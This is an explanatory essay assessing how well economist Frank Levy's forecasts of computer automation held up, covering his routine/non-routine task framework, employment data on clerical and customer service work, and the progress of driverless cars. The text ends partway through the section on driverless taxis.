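# Frank Levy's forecasts of what computers can and cannot do, and how they held up

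## What Levy said computers could do, and how he revised it

Frank Levy, an economist and professor emeritus at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), has written since the early 2000s, mostly with co-authors, about which work computers take over and which they leave to people. He developed the original framework with David Autor, another MIT economist, and Richard Murnane, of Harvard's Graduate School of Education. He later applied it to lawyers with Dana Remus, a law professor at the University of North Carolina. The framework spread well beyond economics. Susskind's critique of it, *Re-Thinking the Capabilities of Technology in Economics* (2018), listed the World Bank, the International Monetary Fund and the White House among the framework's users.

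Levy and his co-authors break every job into tasks, because computers usually take over tasks and seldom whole jobs. In *Dancing with Robots*, Levy and Murnane (2013) divide washing dishes into clearing the table, applying soap and hot water, scrubbing, rinsing, drying and stacking. A dishwasher does all of these except clearing and stacking, which a person still does.

### The 2003 framework

In *The Skill Content of Recent Technological Change* (2003), Autor, Levy and Murnane wanted to explain why firms and industries that adopted computers also came to employ more college graduates. Economists had documented the correlation many times, but the usual explanation, that new technology favors skilled workers, did little more than restate it. Autor, Levy and Murnane asked what a computer does. They started with the Jacquard loom of 1801, which wove patterns according to holes in punched cards.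 On their account, a modern computer works the same way. It carries out stored instructions quickly and exactly, and those instructions must specify in advance what the machine will do in each situation.

A task is routine if a machine can do it by following explicit programmed rules, and non-routine if people do not understand the rules well enough to write them as code. How dull the work is doesn't matter. Deciphering the handwriting on a personal check is a minor chore for most adults, but it counted as non-routine in 2003 because nobody could state the rules for it.

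Levy and his coauthors combined this distinction with a second one, between manual work and work with information, and made a prediction for each combination. A computer substitutes for a worker when it does the task in the worker's place, and complements the worker when it helps them do the task better.

| | Routine tasks | Non-routine tasks |
|---|---|---|
| **Analytic and interactive** | Record-keeping; calculation; repetitive customer service, such as a bank teller's | Forming and testing hypotheses; medical diagnosis; legal writing; persuading and selling; managing others |
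| *Predicted effect of computers* | Substantial substitution | Strong complementarity |
| **Manual** | Picking or sorting; repetitive assembly | Janitorial services; truck driving |
| *Predicted effect of computers* | Substantial substitution | Limited opportunities for either |

A short equation carries the economic argument:

Q = (L_R + C)^(1−β) · L_N^β

Here Q is output, L_R is routine labor, L_N is non-routine labor and C is computer capital. The exponent β, a number between 0 and 1, is the weight of non-routine work in production. Routine labor and computer capital are added together in the bracket, so firms can substitute one for the other. The wage for a unit of routine work therefore has to match the price of the computing power that could replace it, and falls when that price falls. Non-routine labor multiplies the bracket, so an extra hour of non-routine work is worth more when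 people or machines do more routine work.

For example, if β is one half and the price of computing falls by half, the routine wage also halves. Firms then use four times as much routine input for each unit of non-routine labor, and the non-routine wage doubles. Workers who can do either kind of work shift toward non-routine work, so computers supply all of the extra routine input.

The authors found support for this in American job data from 1960 to 1998. But the model predicts gains for non-routine workers only because its equation doesn't let computers (C) substitute for non-routine labor (L_N). If it did, nothing in the model would protect the non-routine wage.

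Autor and colleagues left open the possibility that this boundary would move, writing that tasks demanding flexibility, creativity and complex communication did not "(yet)" lend themselves to computerization. In a footnote, they set aside software that learns patterns, such as neural networks, as still under development and of little consequence so far. Speech recognition at the time could pick out words and short phrases but handle only rudimentary conversation.

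### Learned rules enter the argument

Within two years, the subject of that footnote had become central to *The New Division of Labor* (Levy and Murnane 2004). The book describes a General Electric technician who came to repair an ice-maker in June 2003 with a work order that gave the address only as "HOUSE". Speech recognition software had taken the call, though the technician blamed inexperienced operators at a new call center in Costa Rica. The software had read menus to the customer, identified the ice-maker as the problem and booked a time, but it could not yet recognize a street address. Mortgage underwriting, which had provided a decent living twenty years earlier, was by then almost wholly computerized. Crossing a crowded room to pick an apple from a bowl, which a four-year-old can do, was still an unsolved problem in programming.

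Levy and Murnane expected the boundary between human and computer work to keep shifting in the same direction. They thought well-paid human work would concentrate in what they called expert thinking (solving problems that have no routine answer) and complex communication (exchanging a particular interpretation of information, as in teaching or selling).

*How Computerized Work and Globalization Shape Human Skill Demands* (2005), a paper they adapted from the book, sets out the theory behind these examples most plainly. It already contains the distinction between deductive and inductive rules, and the two conditions for substitution that they restated and named in 2013. In the 2003 framework, a computer needed rules that a programmer could write down. The important change to that framework came early, because by 2005 a computer could also use rules that a statistical procedure had estimated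 from past cases.

### The two conditions

In the 2013 version, a computer can substitute for a person at a task only if two conditions hold. The information condition is that all the information the task requires can be identified and acquired in a form computers can process. The processing condition is that rules can describe how to process that information. Levy and Murnane allowed two kinds of rules.

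Deductive rules are step-by-step instructions of the form "if this, then that". The airport kiosk that prints boarding passes runs on them. It checks whether the name on the credit card matches a name in the reservation database. If it does, the kiosk checks for a seat assignment; if not, it sends the passenger to a desk agent. The designers did not have to foresee every problem a traveller might have, because a person handles anything unforeseen.

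Inductive rules are equations estimated from past cases, and Levy also calls their use pattern recognition. His standard example is Desktop Underwriter, the software of the American mortgage company Fannie Mae. Low credit ratings and small savings both make default more likely, but nobody can lay out the relationship as a chain of logical steps. Fannie Mae's statisticians therefore used a large sample of approved mortgages to estimate how much weight each item in an application should carry in predicting default. As Levy and Murnane described it in 2005, the equation turned fourteen items into a probability that the borrower would default within four years. They also noted that the sample left out applicants whom lenders had refused, a flaw with little practical effect. In the 2013 account, a broker still decides whether the estimated risk is acceptable.

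In the third example, someone asks Siri, the voice assistant on Apple's iPhone, "Can a dog jump over a house?" and gets directory listings for nearby kennels. Levy and Murnane explained that Siri used two sets of inductive rules, one to recognize the spoken words and another to work out their meaning. The first set worked, but the second failed because it lacked common sense, by which they meant the thousands of facts too obvious for anyone to mention, such as that a dropped hammer falls down and not sideways. Siri could give a basketball score because its makers had trained it on sports questions, but engineers did not yet know how to put enough common sense into software to answer the question about the dog.

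Common sense is mostly a problem for the information condition, while the processing condition fails on other tasks. The child who fetches the apple has to turn a flat pattern of light on the retina into an understanding of where the legs and furniture are, and then into movement. No one could write or estimate the rules for this. Computers also could not solve problems that the rule-writers had never anticipated. Levy and Murnane gave an example from a car repair shop, where a customer complained that the air conditioning blew warm whenever the car stopped at a light. The compressor, the refrigerant and the electrical signals all passed the standard tests. The car had been in a front-end collision, and whoever repaired it had reversed two wires, which made the radiator fan run backwards, a fault that no diagnostic procedure covered.

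Engineers can often get around both conditions by simplifying the task. Amazon, for example, gives customers buttons and boxes instead of trying to extract their orders from chatty emails. Levy and Murnane saw the need for this kind of structure decreasing as chips got faster and data more plentiful. They titled their account of the limits "What Computers Don't Do (Yet)".

One weakness of the two conditions as a forecasting tool is that it is much easier to tell that a task satisfies them after a machine has done it than before. Levy and Murnane could explain why Siri failed, but they could not tell from the conditions how long it would keep failing.

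### Routine that nobody noticed

Remus and Levy (2017), in *Can Robots Be Lawyers?*, took the argument about learned rules a step further. They renamed inductive rules "data-driven instructions" and asked what it means when such a rule predicts an expert's decisions. Suppose a judge hears malpractice suits. Code each past decision as Y, with 1 for the plaintiff and 0 for the defendant, describe each case by characteristics X₁, X₂ and so on, and estimate

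Y = b₁X₁ + b₂X₂ + … + error

where each b is the weight of one characteristic. If the equation fits well, the judge has been treating like cases alike. The judge may experience every decision as a fresh exercise of judgment, but the work has a structure, and in that sense it is routine. A good part of what looks like professional discretion might turn out this way.

If a judge decides identical cases differently from one year to the next, a computer has no pattern to find. An equation estimated on one type of case may also be wrong for another. For example, if all the past plaintiffs were women, the prediction for a man may be off. Remus and Levy thought this was a general weakness of statistical models, which have trouble with contingencies outside their training data. They also thought that no set of instructions could handle unscripted conversation "at the present time". To follow a conversation,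 a listener has to understand the surrounding words as well as who is speaking, with what motive and in what mood.

The same paper describes latent semantic analysis, a technique that looks more significant now than it did then. It estimates what words mean from the other words in the documents where they appear. If "automobile" and "vehicle" both tend to appear in documents that also contain "safety", "braking" and "distance", the software treats the two words as probably meaning the same thing. Remus and Levy used the technique to explain how a program could match similar clauses in two contracts, and added in a note that neural networks were taking over this work.

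Between 2003 and 2017, Levy changed his mind about what counts as a rule. He first mentioned learned rules only in a footnote, then treated them as equal to written ones, and finally used them to argue that some expert judgment had been routine all along. His list of what people would keep doing changed much less. Throughout, he left common sense, unforeseen problems and unscripted conversation to people, each time qualifying the claim with "yet" or "today".

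### Must a machine work the way a person does?

The 2003 definition of non-routine work draws on a remark by the philosopher Michael Polanyi, "We can know more than we can tell." People ride bicycles and recognize faces without being able to explain how. In *Polanyi's Paradox and the Shape of Employment Growth*, Autor (2014) used this idea to explain the history of computerization. Programmers had to understand every step of a task before they could automate it, so tasks that rely on tacit knowledge were hard to automate. Machine learning offered a way around this, because a machine could infer from examples the rules that people apply but cannot state. Autor still judged the obstacles to automating flexibility, judgment and common sense to be immense.

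Susskind thinks this explanation is wrong even in its updated form. Autor, and later Remus and Levy, supposed that a learning machine uncovers the hidden rules people follow. Susskind replies that many machines follow rules no person ever followed. One of his examples is a Stanford system that classifies skin blemishes as accurately as dermatologists do, by searching for patterns across 129,450 past cases. Another is AlphaGo, the Google DeepMind program that beat the Go champion Lee Sedol in 2016. In the second game it placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, which human players had long considered an awful move, and it went on to win. A later version learned only by playing against itself for three days. If machines can find their own methods, a skill is no longer safe from automation just because people can't explain it. Susskind would replace "routine" with "routinisable", meaning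 that some routine exists that would let a machine do the task.

Levy's own work partly answers this objection. As early as 2003, Autor and colleagues called it a fallacy to think that a computer must reproduce everything a worker does. They pointed to cash machines, which replaced many of a teller's functions without verifying signatures or making polite conversation. That reply covers only cases where a machine skips part of the job. The mortgage software is a better reply. Fannie Mae's statisticians fitted their equation to actual defaults rather than underwriters' opinions, so it didn't need to resemble an underwriter's reasoning, and it still satisfied the processing condition. Taken literally, that condition requires only that some rule exist, which is very nearly what Susskind proposes.

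Susskind's objection to the judge example, which he quotes from a 2016 draft, is stronger. If an equation closely fits a judge's verdicts to the facts of the cases, the judge is consistent but may not reason as the equation does. Susskind is also right that Levy and his co-authors based their list of safe tasks on what people find hard to put into words, which is a poor guide to what a machine can learn. But his replacement term, "routinisable", is no better than the processing condition for predicting what computers will do next, because nobody can say which tasks are routinisable until someone finds the routine.

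### The limit after language models

In Levy's terms, a language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, is an enormous set of inductive rules estimated from text. Since these models became widely available, he has written about them mostly in relation to geography. He and Scott Abrahams, an economist at Louisiana State University, studied which American cities stand to gain or lose from them. According to Augusta Business Daily's *Simon Says*, they started from the premise that such software could complete 15 percent of all the tasks people now perform, and that 19 percent of the workforce is in occupations where it might do at least half of the tasks. The exposed workers include business analysts and programmers, whose work is largely producing words or code. The Star reported in *How AI could reshape the economic geography of America* (2024) that the two economists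 did not equate exposure with sweeping job losses. Levy's latest traceable statement on the subject is from 9 May 2025, in *The Geography of GenAI*, an episode of a Moody's podcast.

Autor has also changed his view. By 2024 he was arguing that AI can combine rules with acquired experience, and so could help more workers make decisions now reserved for doctors, lawyers and other elite experts.

Siri's trouble with questions like the one about the dog and the house reflected a limit of software in 2013 that no longer holds. By the end of 2024, The Star was describing generative AI as able to answer questions and draft reports, often as well as a person would.

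Dependability is a separate issue that Remus and Levy did not describe. Their fitted equation always gives the same answer for the same facts, but a language model can answer a question correctly and then get it wrong when asked again. An employer who wants to remove the person from a task must consider this inconsistency.

Skill with text also does not show whether a computer can interpret a pattern of light and then move, as the child in the crowded room must.

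Computers can now also do more of what the other two items on Levy's list cover. People ordinarily use language models through unscripted conversation, though it is less clear how well the models judge a speaker's motives. AI systems have also solved new problems, including mathematical questions that had been open for decades until 2026. But a mathematics problem meets the information condition from the start, because everything relevant is already written in symbols, whereas in the repair shop somebody had to discover that the car had once been in a collision. The processing condition has lost most of its force as a limit on computers. The information condition has kept more of its force, especially where someone has to go and find facts that are not yet in writing.

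## Routine jobs and customer service

In 2013 Levy and Murnane expected people's work to center on solving unstructured problems, working with new information, and non-routine manual tasks such as cleaning a building. They expected computers and low-wage workers abroad to do most of the rest, including much clerical and production work. The forecast partly described an existing trend, because routine work had been declining in the United States since the 1970s. Levy's 2003 paper with Autor and Murnane has the most detailed evidence of that decline.

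### What workers did, 1960 to 1998

Employment statistics record people's occupations but not the tasks they do at work. Autor and colleagues got that information from the *Dictionary of Occupational Titles*, for which Department of Labor examiners observed workplaces and rated more than 12,000 occupations on 44 characteristics. The economists picked one rating for each of five kinds of task and matched the ratings to census and survey records of American workers. The ratings have no natural unit, so the economists converted them to percentiles of the 1960 workforce, which makes the 1960 average 50 for every kind of task.

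| Kind of task | Rating that stands for it | 1970 average | 1998 average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Non-routine analytic | Mathematical reasoning | 51.9 | 58.7 |
| Non-routine interactive | Directing, controlling and planning activities | 50.7 | 62.2 |
| Routine cognitive | Working to set limits, tolerances or standards | 53.1 | 44.4 |
| Routine manual | Finger dexterity | 53.5 | 49.2 |
| Non-routine manual | Eye-hand-foot coordination | 46.2 | 41.3 |

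Routine cognitive work and routine manual work both grew during the 1960s. The cognitive kind began to fall in the 1970s and the manual kind in the 1980s. Women's jobs changed most, with their average for interactive work rising from 28 in 1970 to 60 in 1998.

The evidence connecting these shifts to computers comes from comparing industries. Industries that relied heavily on routine work in 1960 later bought more computers. If one industry's routine share was 10 percentage points higher than another's in 1960, its share of workers using a computer was an estimated 13 points or so higher by 1997. From the 1970s on, the industries that computerized fastest also moved furthest from routine toward non-routine work. There was no significant relationship of this kind in the 1960s, before computers could have mattered much.

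The spread of computers was enough to account for the entire average decline in routine work within industries in the 1990s. But it poorly predicted the decline in any particular industry, explaining no more than 12 percent of the variation among industries.

Among workers who had only finished high school, those in fast-computerizing industries also moved out of routine work, so the rise in college attendance doesn't fully explain the shift. The work within individual occupations changed too. In 1976 the government's occupational handbook described secretaries as typing, taking shorthand and dealing with callers. By 2000 it described them as training new staff and doing research on the internet. Among occupations that examiners re-rated between 1977 and 1991, those with the largest increases in computer use had lost the most routine cognitive work. The researchers found no such link for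 routine manual work.

They then estimated how much of the growing demand for college graduates this could explain. When they counted only workers' movement between occupations, the changes they linked to computers explained 20 to 25 percent of the growth from 1970 to 1998. When they also counted changes within occupations, the share was 60 to 90 percent for 1980 to 1998. They called the estimates illustrative because firms decide on computers and job tasks together.

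The results also depend on the choice of ratings. With broader composite measures, the link between computers and routine cognitive work was significant only in the 1990s. The dictionary's coverage of service occupations was also limited.

Non-routine manual work fell in every decade. Autor and colleagues counted this neither for nor against their model, which gave computers little role in such work. But the decline fits poorly with the later forecast that people would increasingly do such work.

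### The shrinking middle

Levy and Murnane extended the evidence to 2009 by comparing the growth of each occupation with that of total adult employment in the United States, which had grown by about 49 percent since 1979. Occupations open to computer substitution should have grown more slowly. They found that office and administrative jobs, machine operators, and production, craft and repair workers had all lost share of employment. Low-paid jobs in personal care, food preparation and cleaning gained share, as did high-paid technicians, professionals and managers. Economists call this pattern job polarization.

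Bank tellers are a good example of how slowly automation can replace workers. Although cash machines were in wide use, the number of tellers rose by 8 percent between 1990 and 2011, while total employment rose by 18 percent.

*Which Jobs Will be Affected By Automation Over the Next 5–7 Years?*, the Russell Sage Foundation's summary of Levy's *Computers and populism* (2018), reports that the share of employment in occupations with a large amount of routine work fell from 39.2 percent in 2000 to 33.3 percent in 2016, a decline of about 15 percent.

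The direction fits the forecast, but the grouping is too broad to test it cleanly. It includes transportation, installation and repair, although Levy and his co-authors had counted truck driving and difficult car repairs as non-routine. Production work is a closer match. *How Accurate Are Long-Run Employment Projections?* (Atalay, Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, 2020) puts its share of the workforce at 8.2 percent in 2000 and 6.1 percent in 2019. The share in office and administrative support also fell considerably.

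Even these declines don't show the effect of computers alone. Levy and Murnane pointed out that a task with clear rules is easy to program and also easy to explain to someone 5,000 miles away, so a routine job lost in the United States may have been automated or moved abroad.

Levy and Murnane relied on official projections of job growth between 2010 and 2020. Total employment was projected to grow by 14.3 percent, production jobs by 4.2 percent, office support by 10.3 percent and healthcare support by 34.5 percent. Under these projections, routine occupations would keep adding jobs, but more slowly than the rest of the economy.

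The pandemic made 2020 a bad year to check these projections, so the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the federal agency that produced them, did not evaluate them. *Projections overview and highlights, 2020–30* (Dubina 2021) treated 2020 as an unusually low starting point for later growth. Comparing the projections directly with employment in 2020 would therefore mix the effect of automation with that of the shutdowns.

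The Bureau of Labor Statistics' record in nearby years gives some idea of how reliable such projections are. It missed production's share of employment by 0.06 percentage points for 2022 and 0.29 for 2024. Office support was much harder to predict, with errors of 1.13 and 1.44 points. In both years the bureau did better than a simple statistical benchmark.

The healthcare projection would have been weak evidence for Levy and Murnane even if it had come true exactly. Dubina attributes the strong demand for health workers to an aging population, which would create jobs for nurses and aides no matter what computers could do.

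### Technology or bargaining power

Levy and Murnane also used the decline of routine work to help explain changes in wages. In 1980 a 40-year-old man with a bachelor's degree earned 26 percent more per week than one with only a high school diploma. By 2009 the gap was 84 percent, and the high school graduate's earnings had fallen by 12 percent after inflation.

Economists at the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, reject this kind of explanation in *Unbalanced labor market power is what makes technology—including AI—threatening to workers*. They blame slow wage growth on deliberate policy decisions that gave employers far more power than typical workers, and they consider technology a minor influence that often distracts from those decisions.

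Levy and Murnane had already conceded part of this. They attributed the changing mix of jobs to "multiple factors" and wrote that computers and offshoring were important but not the only causes of high school graduates' declining prospects. Neither this statement nor the 2003 estimates show how important they were. The estimates cannot, because Autor and colleagues measured the demand for college graduates by assuming that employers pay workers the value of what they add to production, which is close to what the institute disputes. If employers can hold wages below that value, a widening pay gap may reflect lost bargaining power as well as a change in the skills firms want.

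The objection has less force against the evidence on tasks, because a general loss of bargaining power would not by itself explain why routine work declined most in the industries that adopted computers fastest. In Levy and Murnane's own index, however, problem-solving and work with new information stopped increasing after 2000, even though computers kept improving. Computers explain the changes in office and factory jobs better than they explain the changes in pay.

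### Scripted calls and unscripted ones

Customer service shows why Levy preferred to forecast tasks rather than jobs. The 2003 paper had classed only the repetitive part of the work as routine. By 2013, Levy and Murnane reported that companies were automating heavily scripted call center work with language software and also sending it to India.

They classed another part of the same occupation as firmly human work. "Anthony Ashton", their pseudonym for a Verizon employee, had diagnosed telephone, internet and television faults from a distance. When a customer said the television had no picture, Ashton combined digital readings on a screen with questions about equipment Ashton couldn't see, such as whether the television was switched on and whether the input was set to the DVD player. Ashton said "a hard part of the job" was convincing customers that the fault lay in their own equipment, since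 they might suspect Verizon of avoiding responsibility.

Levy and Murnane argued that the customer and the company can read the same information differently, so somebody has to establish a shared understanding. Their forecast for customer service therefore depended on how much of the work was scripted and how much involved conversations like Ashton's. It also depended on computers remaining unable to hold those conversations.

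### The 2018 forecast

In *Computers and populism*, Levy looked at three technologies aimed at blue-collar and clerical work: automated customer service responses, industrial robots and long-distance trucks. He estimated that each would cause "modest but visible" job losses within five to seven years, which means 2023 to 2025 if counted from publication. His 2017 draft made the same projection, so the window could also begin a year earlier.

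*Where will call center workers go?*, a post on the online forum LessWrong, reproduces the official counts of customer service representatives in the United States. The number rose from 2.87 million in 2018 to a peak of 2.92 million in 2019. In 2023, when Levy's window began, it was still 2.86 million, less than half a percent below the 2018 figure. In 2024 it fell to 2.73 million, about 5 percent below 2018.

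By these numbers, the losses were modest, but they became visible only in 2024. The comparison is imperfect because Levy estimated jobs lost to a technology, while the counts record everyone still employed. Growing demand for customer service could have hidden losses before 2023, and offshoring or weaker demand could have caused some of the drop afterward.

Much of the decline came after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. If language models caused the losses, Levy was roughly right about the size of the losses but underestimated the technology. He thought many jobs were safe because they required unstructured conversation, which language models can now carry on.

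The robot forecast is harder to score because employment figures alone cannot settle it. Production work had been losing share for at least eighteen years before the paper came out, and some of that work went abroad. A further fall would be consistent with Levy's estimate but would not show that robots caused it. The same is true of a small fall during a period when factories were adding many more robots.

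### AI inside the call center

Some of the best evidence on AI in customer service comes from a Fortune 500 business software firm that used AI to help its support agents rather than replace them. Its chat assistant, built on an OpenAI language model, followed each customer chat and suggested replies, which the agent could use, edit or ignore. The firm introduced the assistant in stages, so economists could compare agents who had it with those who did not yet, using data on 5,172 people.

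With the assistant, agents resolved 15 percent more chats per hour. They finished each chat sooner, handled more at the same time and solved a slightly larger share of the problems. Less skilled and less experienced agents improved the most. In the 2003 paper, by contrast, computers mainly raised the value of highly educated workers. One likely reason for the difference is that a system trained on human work can pass on some of good agents' methods to people who haven't learned them yet.

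In Levy's terms this is complementarity, because a person remains in charge of the conversation, but it can still reduce employment. If the number of chats stays the same, a team that resolves 15 percent more per hour needs about 13 percent fewer hours. Whether jobs disappear depends on how many more customers get in touch when service improves, which a comparison of agents within one firm cannot measure.

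Reports from other employers are less informative. In February 2026 the clothing retailer H&M announced plans to lay off 181 workers at a customer service call center in Chicago, but there is no clear evidence that AI was the reason. Outsource Accelerator, a trade outlet for the outsourcing industry, cites studies by the research firms Gartner and Forrester suggesting that companies that focus on layoffs often rehire for similar roles. This is plausible, but the account is second-hand and comes from an industry that sells this kind of labor.

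Fortune reported that offshore call center employment was rising, even though the Brookings Institution had estimated that 86 percent of a customer service representative's tasks had high potential for automation. Lower pay abroad may be part of the explanation, since a system that saves money in the United States may save nothing in the Philippines. Fortune put monthly wages in Philippine call centers at about $243 to $1,948, compared with an average of about $2,866 in the United States.

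### Which workers AI affects most

More broadly, Levy predicted in his 2018 paper that near-term AI would hit blue-collar, clerical and other mid-skilled work hardest. He thought janitors and home health aides would be fairly safe because their jobs involve unstructured movement or conversation, and highly skilled workers would be fairly safe because their thinking is unstructured. The Russell Sage Foundation gives medical transcription and assembly line work as examples of vulnerable mid-skilled jobs.

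Near the end of the period Levy's forecast covered, employment data gave the claim some support, though the effect was small. According to Gizmodo's *American Jobs With AI Exposure Really Are Starting to Disappear, Data Show*, employment in 18 occupations exposed to AI fell by 0.2 percent between May 2024 and May 2025, while total employment rose by 0.8 percent. Excluding medical secretaries and administrative assistants, who were in strong demand, employment in the exposed occupations fell by 1.6 percent. That demand doesn't show that AI can't do medical secretaries' work, since growth in healthcare can create clerical jobs even as software takes over clerical tasks.

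After the forecast period ended, the evidence on highly skilled workers became less favorable to Levy. CMSWire's *Anthropic Finds Customer Service Reps Among Jobs Most Vulnerable to AI* describes a measure of how exposed jobs are to AI, created by Anthropic, the developer of Claude. The measure combines the tasks language models could do in theory with the tasks people automate at work using Anthropic's products. Computer programmers and financial analysts ranked among the most exposed, alongside customer service representatives. The measure probably gives extra weight to occupations that already use those products. Even so, the result is hard to reconcile with the idea that unstructured thinking protects a job.

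The Star's *Forget coders, the real AI threat is in the back office* (2026) reported that mass layoffs at Meta, Block and other Silicon Valley companies had hit technology workers hardest. But many economists worried more about customer service representatives, bookkeepers, payroll clerks and human resources specialists, a larger group that gets less attention. They also remained broadly skeptical that AI would cause mass unemployment soon.

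A working paper by Michelle Yin and co-authors supports that concern. Yin told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that secretaries and routine clerks were the most affected, not computer scientists or data scientists. Yin thinks the usual exposure measures understate the effect on older workers, people of color and people without college degrees. The newspaper cited medical records specialists, who earn about $50,000 a year and typically need no degree. Women hold more than 90 percent of these jobs, and many of them work from home.

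These findings are compatible because the amount of work software can do may not match the harm to the people who do that work now. Levy's warning about clerical workers still looks sound in 2026. His expectation that AI would largely leave highly skilled work unaffected was reasonable for most of the period his forecast covered, but it is no longer a reliable guide to what the software can do.

In the 2018 paper, Levy thought most displaced mid-skilled workers would move into lower-paid jobs, and that AI-related losses would eventually provoke a political reaction. Populist surges are rare, he wrote, but a candidate could set truck drivers, call center operators and factory workers against an elite that included software developers. Such a campaign would draw on many of the regional and educational divisions of the 2016 presidential election. Levy expected existing AI to disrupt the mix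 of occupations by 2040, but on balance he thought there was some time to prepare policies for workers who would lose their jobs.

Customer service employment changed too little up to 2023 to test the prediction well. If programmers become as vulnerable as call center operators, a political candidate may find it harder to present software developers as the winners.

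## Driving

Truck drivers were another large group in Levy's 2018 forecast. By then, critics had spent years quoting what he and his co-authors wrote about driving in 2003 and 2004, when they thought it would be very hard for computers.

### The left turn

In 2003 Autor, Levy and Murnane used driving to illustrate non-routine work. They quoted Polanyi's remark that schooling in the theory of the motorcar cannot replace a driver's skill. Most adults find it easy to drive through city traffic, but doing so takes visual and motor skills that, they wrote, "cannot at present be described" in programmable rules. They did not expect computers to replace many truck drivers or to help them much.

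Footnotes to the paper list two exceptions. A machine can often do a manual task in well-controlled surroundings because, as Herbert Simon observed in 1960, controlling the environment is a substitute for flexibility. Computers could also take over the routine parts of a mostly non-routine job, as on-board computers did by directing taxis.

Levy and Murnane gave a fuller argument in their 2004 book. A truck driver, they wrote, processes a constant stream of sights, sounds and sensations. A programmer could start with a video camera and other sensors. But a driver who turns left across oncoming cars has to weigh so much at once that Levy and Murnane found it "hard to imagine discovering the set of rules" that would reproduce what the driver does. Their argument has two premises and a conclusion:

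1. A computer can drive only if it has rules to follow.
2. Nobody can discover the rules for driving in traffic.
3. Computers will therefore not take over driving soon.

Levy and Murnane were wrong to think that nobody could discover the rules. People still can't write down everything a driver does in a left turn, but a computer can also use inductive rules. Levy and Murnane knew about such rules from mortgage software but didn't expect them to work for something as complicated as traffic. They also asked for rules that would reproduce a driver's behavior, when a computer only needs rules that get the car safely through the turn.

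### From the desert to public roads

In March 2004 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a race for driverless vehicles over 142 miles of the Mojave Desert. None finished, and the best, from Carnegie Mellon University, covered just over seven miles. Levy and Murnane's pessimism looked reasonable that year. In October 2005, five vehicles completed a 132-mile desert course, and Stanford University's entry won in just under seven hours. Its software used lasers to find smooth ground nearby, then learned from those patches what drivable ground farther ahead looked like on camera, so nobody had to write a rule for recognizing a desert track.

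DARPA's desert courses had no oncoming traffic. In 2007 the agency moved the competition to the streets of a closed air base and added traffic, and six vehicles finished. In October 2010 Google announced that it had modified several Toyota Priuses to drive themselves.

In *Race Against the Machine* (2011), the economist Erik Brynjolfsson and the MIT researcher Andrew McAfee set that announcement beside the 2004 book to show how far technology had outrun expectations. They called the book carefully researched, and if good researchers could be so wrong within six years, other people's ideas about the limits of computers were probably out of date too. Frey and Osborne (2013) quoted the left-turn sentence for a similar purpose in *The Future of Employment*, to introduce their study of which jobs computers might take over. Brynjolfsson and McAfee returned to the case in *The Second Machine Age*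 and argued that computers were also making progress in pattern recognition and complex communication, the two areas where Levy and Murnane had expected people to keep their advantage.

One reply is that a driverless car in a mapped area does not match a human driver, who can take an unfamiliar road in another state, in the snow. Google's cars in 2010 still had a person behind the wheel, and Levy has pointed out that the early driverless cars had only a low level of autonomy. Brynjolfsson and McAfee also overstated the book's claim when they wrote that it asserted driving was not automatable, since the book said only "hard to imagine."

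The reply is fair about driving in general, but it fails for the left-turn example. A car with a map of the intersection must still predict what oncoming drivers will do. Once a car can make that turn reliably in one city, engineers have found rules that Levy and Murnane could not imagine anyone finding.

People at Google made the opposite mistake and overestimated the technology. In 2011 Sebastian Thrun, who founded the company's research laboratory, wrote that its prototypes could "drive anywhere a car can legally drive" (Leonard, Mindell and Stayton, *Autonomous Vehicles, Mobility, and Employment Policy*, 2020). In 2012 Google's co-founder Sergey Brin said ordinary people would experience the technology within five years. The company's driverless taxi service, by then called Waymo, opened to the general public in the Phoenix area in October 2020, about three years later than Brin had predicted.

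### How a car drives without written rules

A driverless car first has to work out what is around it. It collects data from cameras, radar and usually lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Machine learning software then identifies vehicles, cyclists, pedestrians and traffic signals. The software learns to do this from many examples, so engineers do not have to define what a cyclist looks like in every light and from every angle.

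The car also carries a detailed map that engineers prepared in advance. The software calculates what the sensors should detect at a given spot, compares this with what they do detect, and uses the difference to correct its estimate of the car's position. Leonard and colleagues explain that this can locate the car to within a few centimeters. The software then predicts where everything that moves will go, chooses a path, and converts it into steering and braking. In a left turn, it has to estimate whether an oncoming driver will slow down and whether someone on the sidewalk is about to cross. Other people react to the car, so the predictions depend on which path it takes.

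Finally, the company chooses where the car will operate. A Level 4 vehicle needs no driver within a restricted area, while a Level 5 vehicle could go anywhere a person could drive. A company with Level 4 cars can choose well-mapped streets and mild weather. This is a partial version of what Simon described, since the company controls which streets the car uses but not who else is on them. A footnote in the 2003 paper therefore contained part of the solution, although the main text did not suggest that it could work in city traffic.

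Maps are expensive to make, and they go out of date when roads change. If a map is wrong, the software or a human operator has to notice quickly.

In 2013, Google found that people supervising a prototype self-driving car on long trips stopped paying attention. One person, alone in the car, slept for 27 minutes while it drove at 60 miles per hour on a California highway. After this experiment, Google chose to remove the driver. The decision matters for employment because a system that needs constant supervision still needs a driver.

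### The ball and the child

By 2013 Levy and Murnane had a different explanation of what made driving hard. They asked readers to imagine a softball rolling into the street ten feet ahead of their car. A collision avoidance system's laser detects a ball three and a half inches across, which poses little danger in itself, and a newly licensed teenager might react as the system does. An experienced driver brakes because a child may be running after the ball.

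They used this example to illustrate the information condition. The car has measured the ball correctly but lacks a fact that most adults know. They argued that city driving requires a lot of such common sense, as well as the skill to stay on the road. Google had simplified the job by giving its car hand-edited maps of a limited number of roads and a human driver for emergencies.

This account explained the problem better than the 2004 book had, and accurately described how engineers were getting around it. But the same paper listed "safely driving a truck" among the tasks that rules cannot describe well, because of the optical recognition and fine muscle control involved. Levy and Murnane expected computers to have little effect on the share of the workforce doing such tasks.

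The ball turned out to be less of a problem than it seemed. Engineers can make a car slow down for any object that enters its path, and software trained on enough traffic may learn that people tend to follow balls. Rare situations are harder because the training data contain few examples of them. In 2020 Leonard and colleagues still considered it extremely difficult for a car to interpret a hand wave from another driver.

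### Driverless taxis

Engineers still had trouble with left turns long after 2010. The hardest is the unprotected left, where no light or sign stops the other traffic. Popular Science's *Left turns are hard for self-driving cars and people alike* gives the example of a driver pulling out of a driveway, who must find a gap in the traffic from the left without getting in the way of cars from the right.

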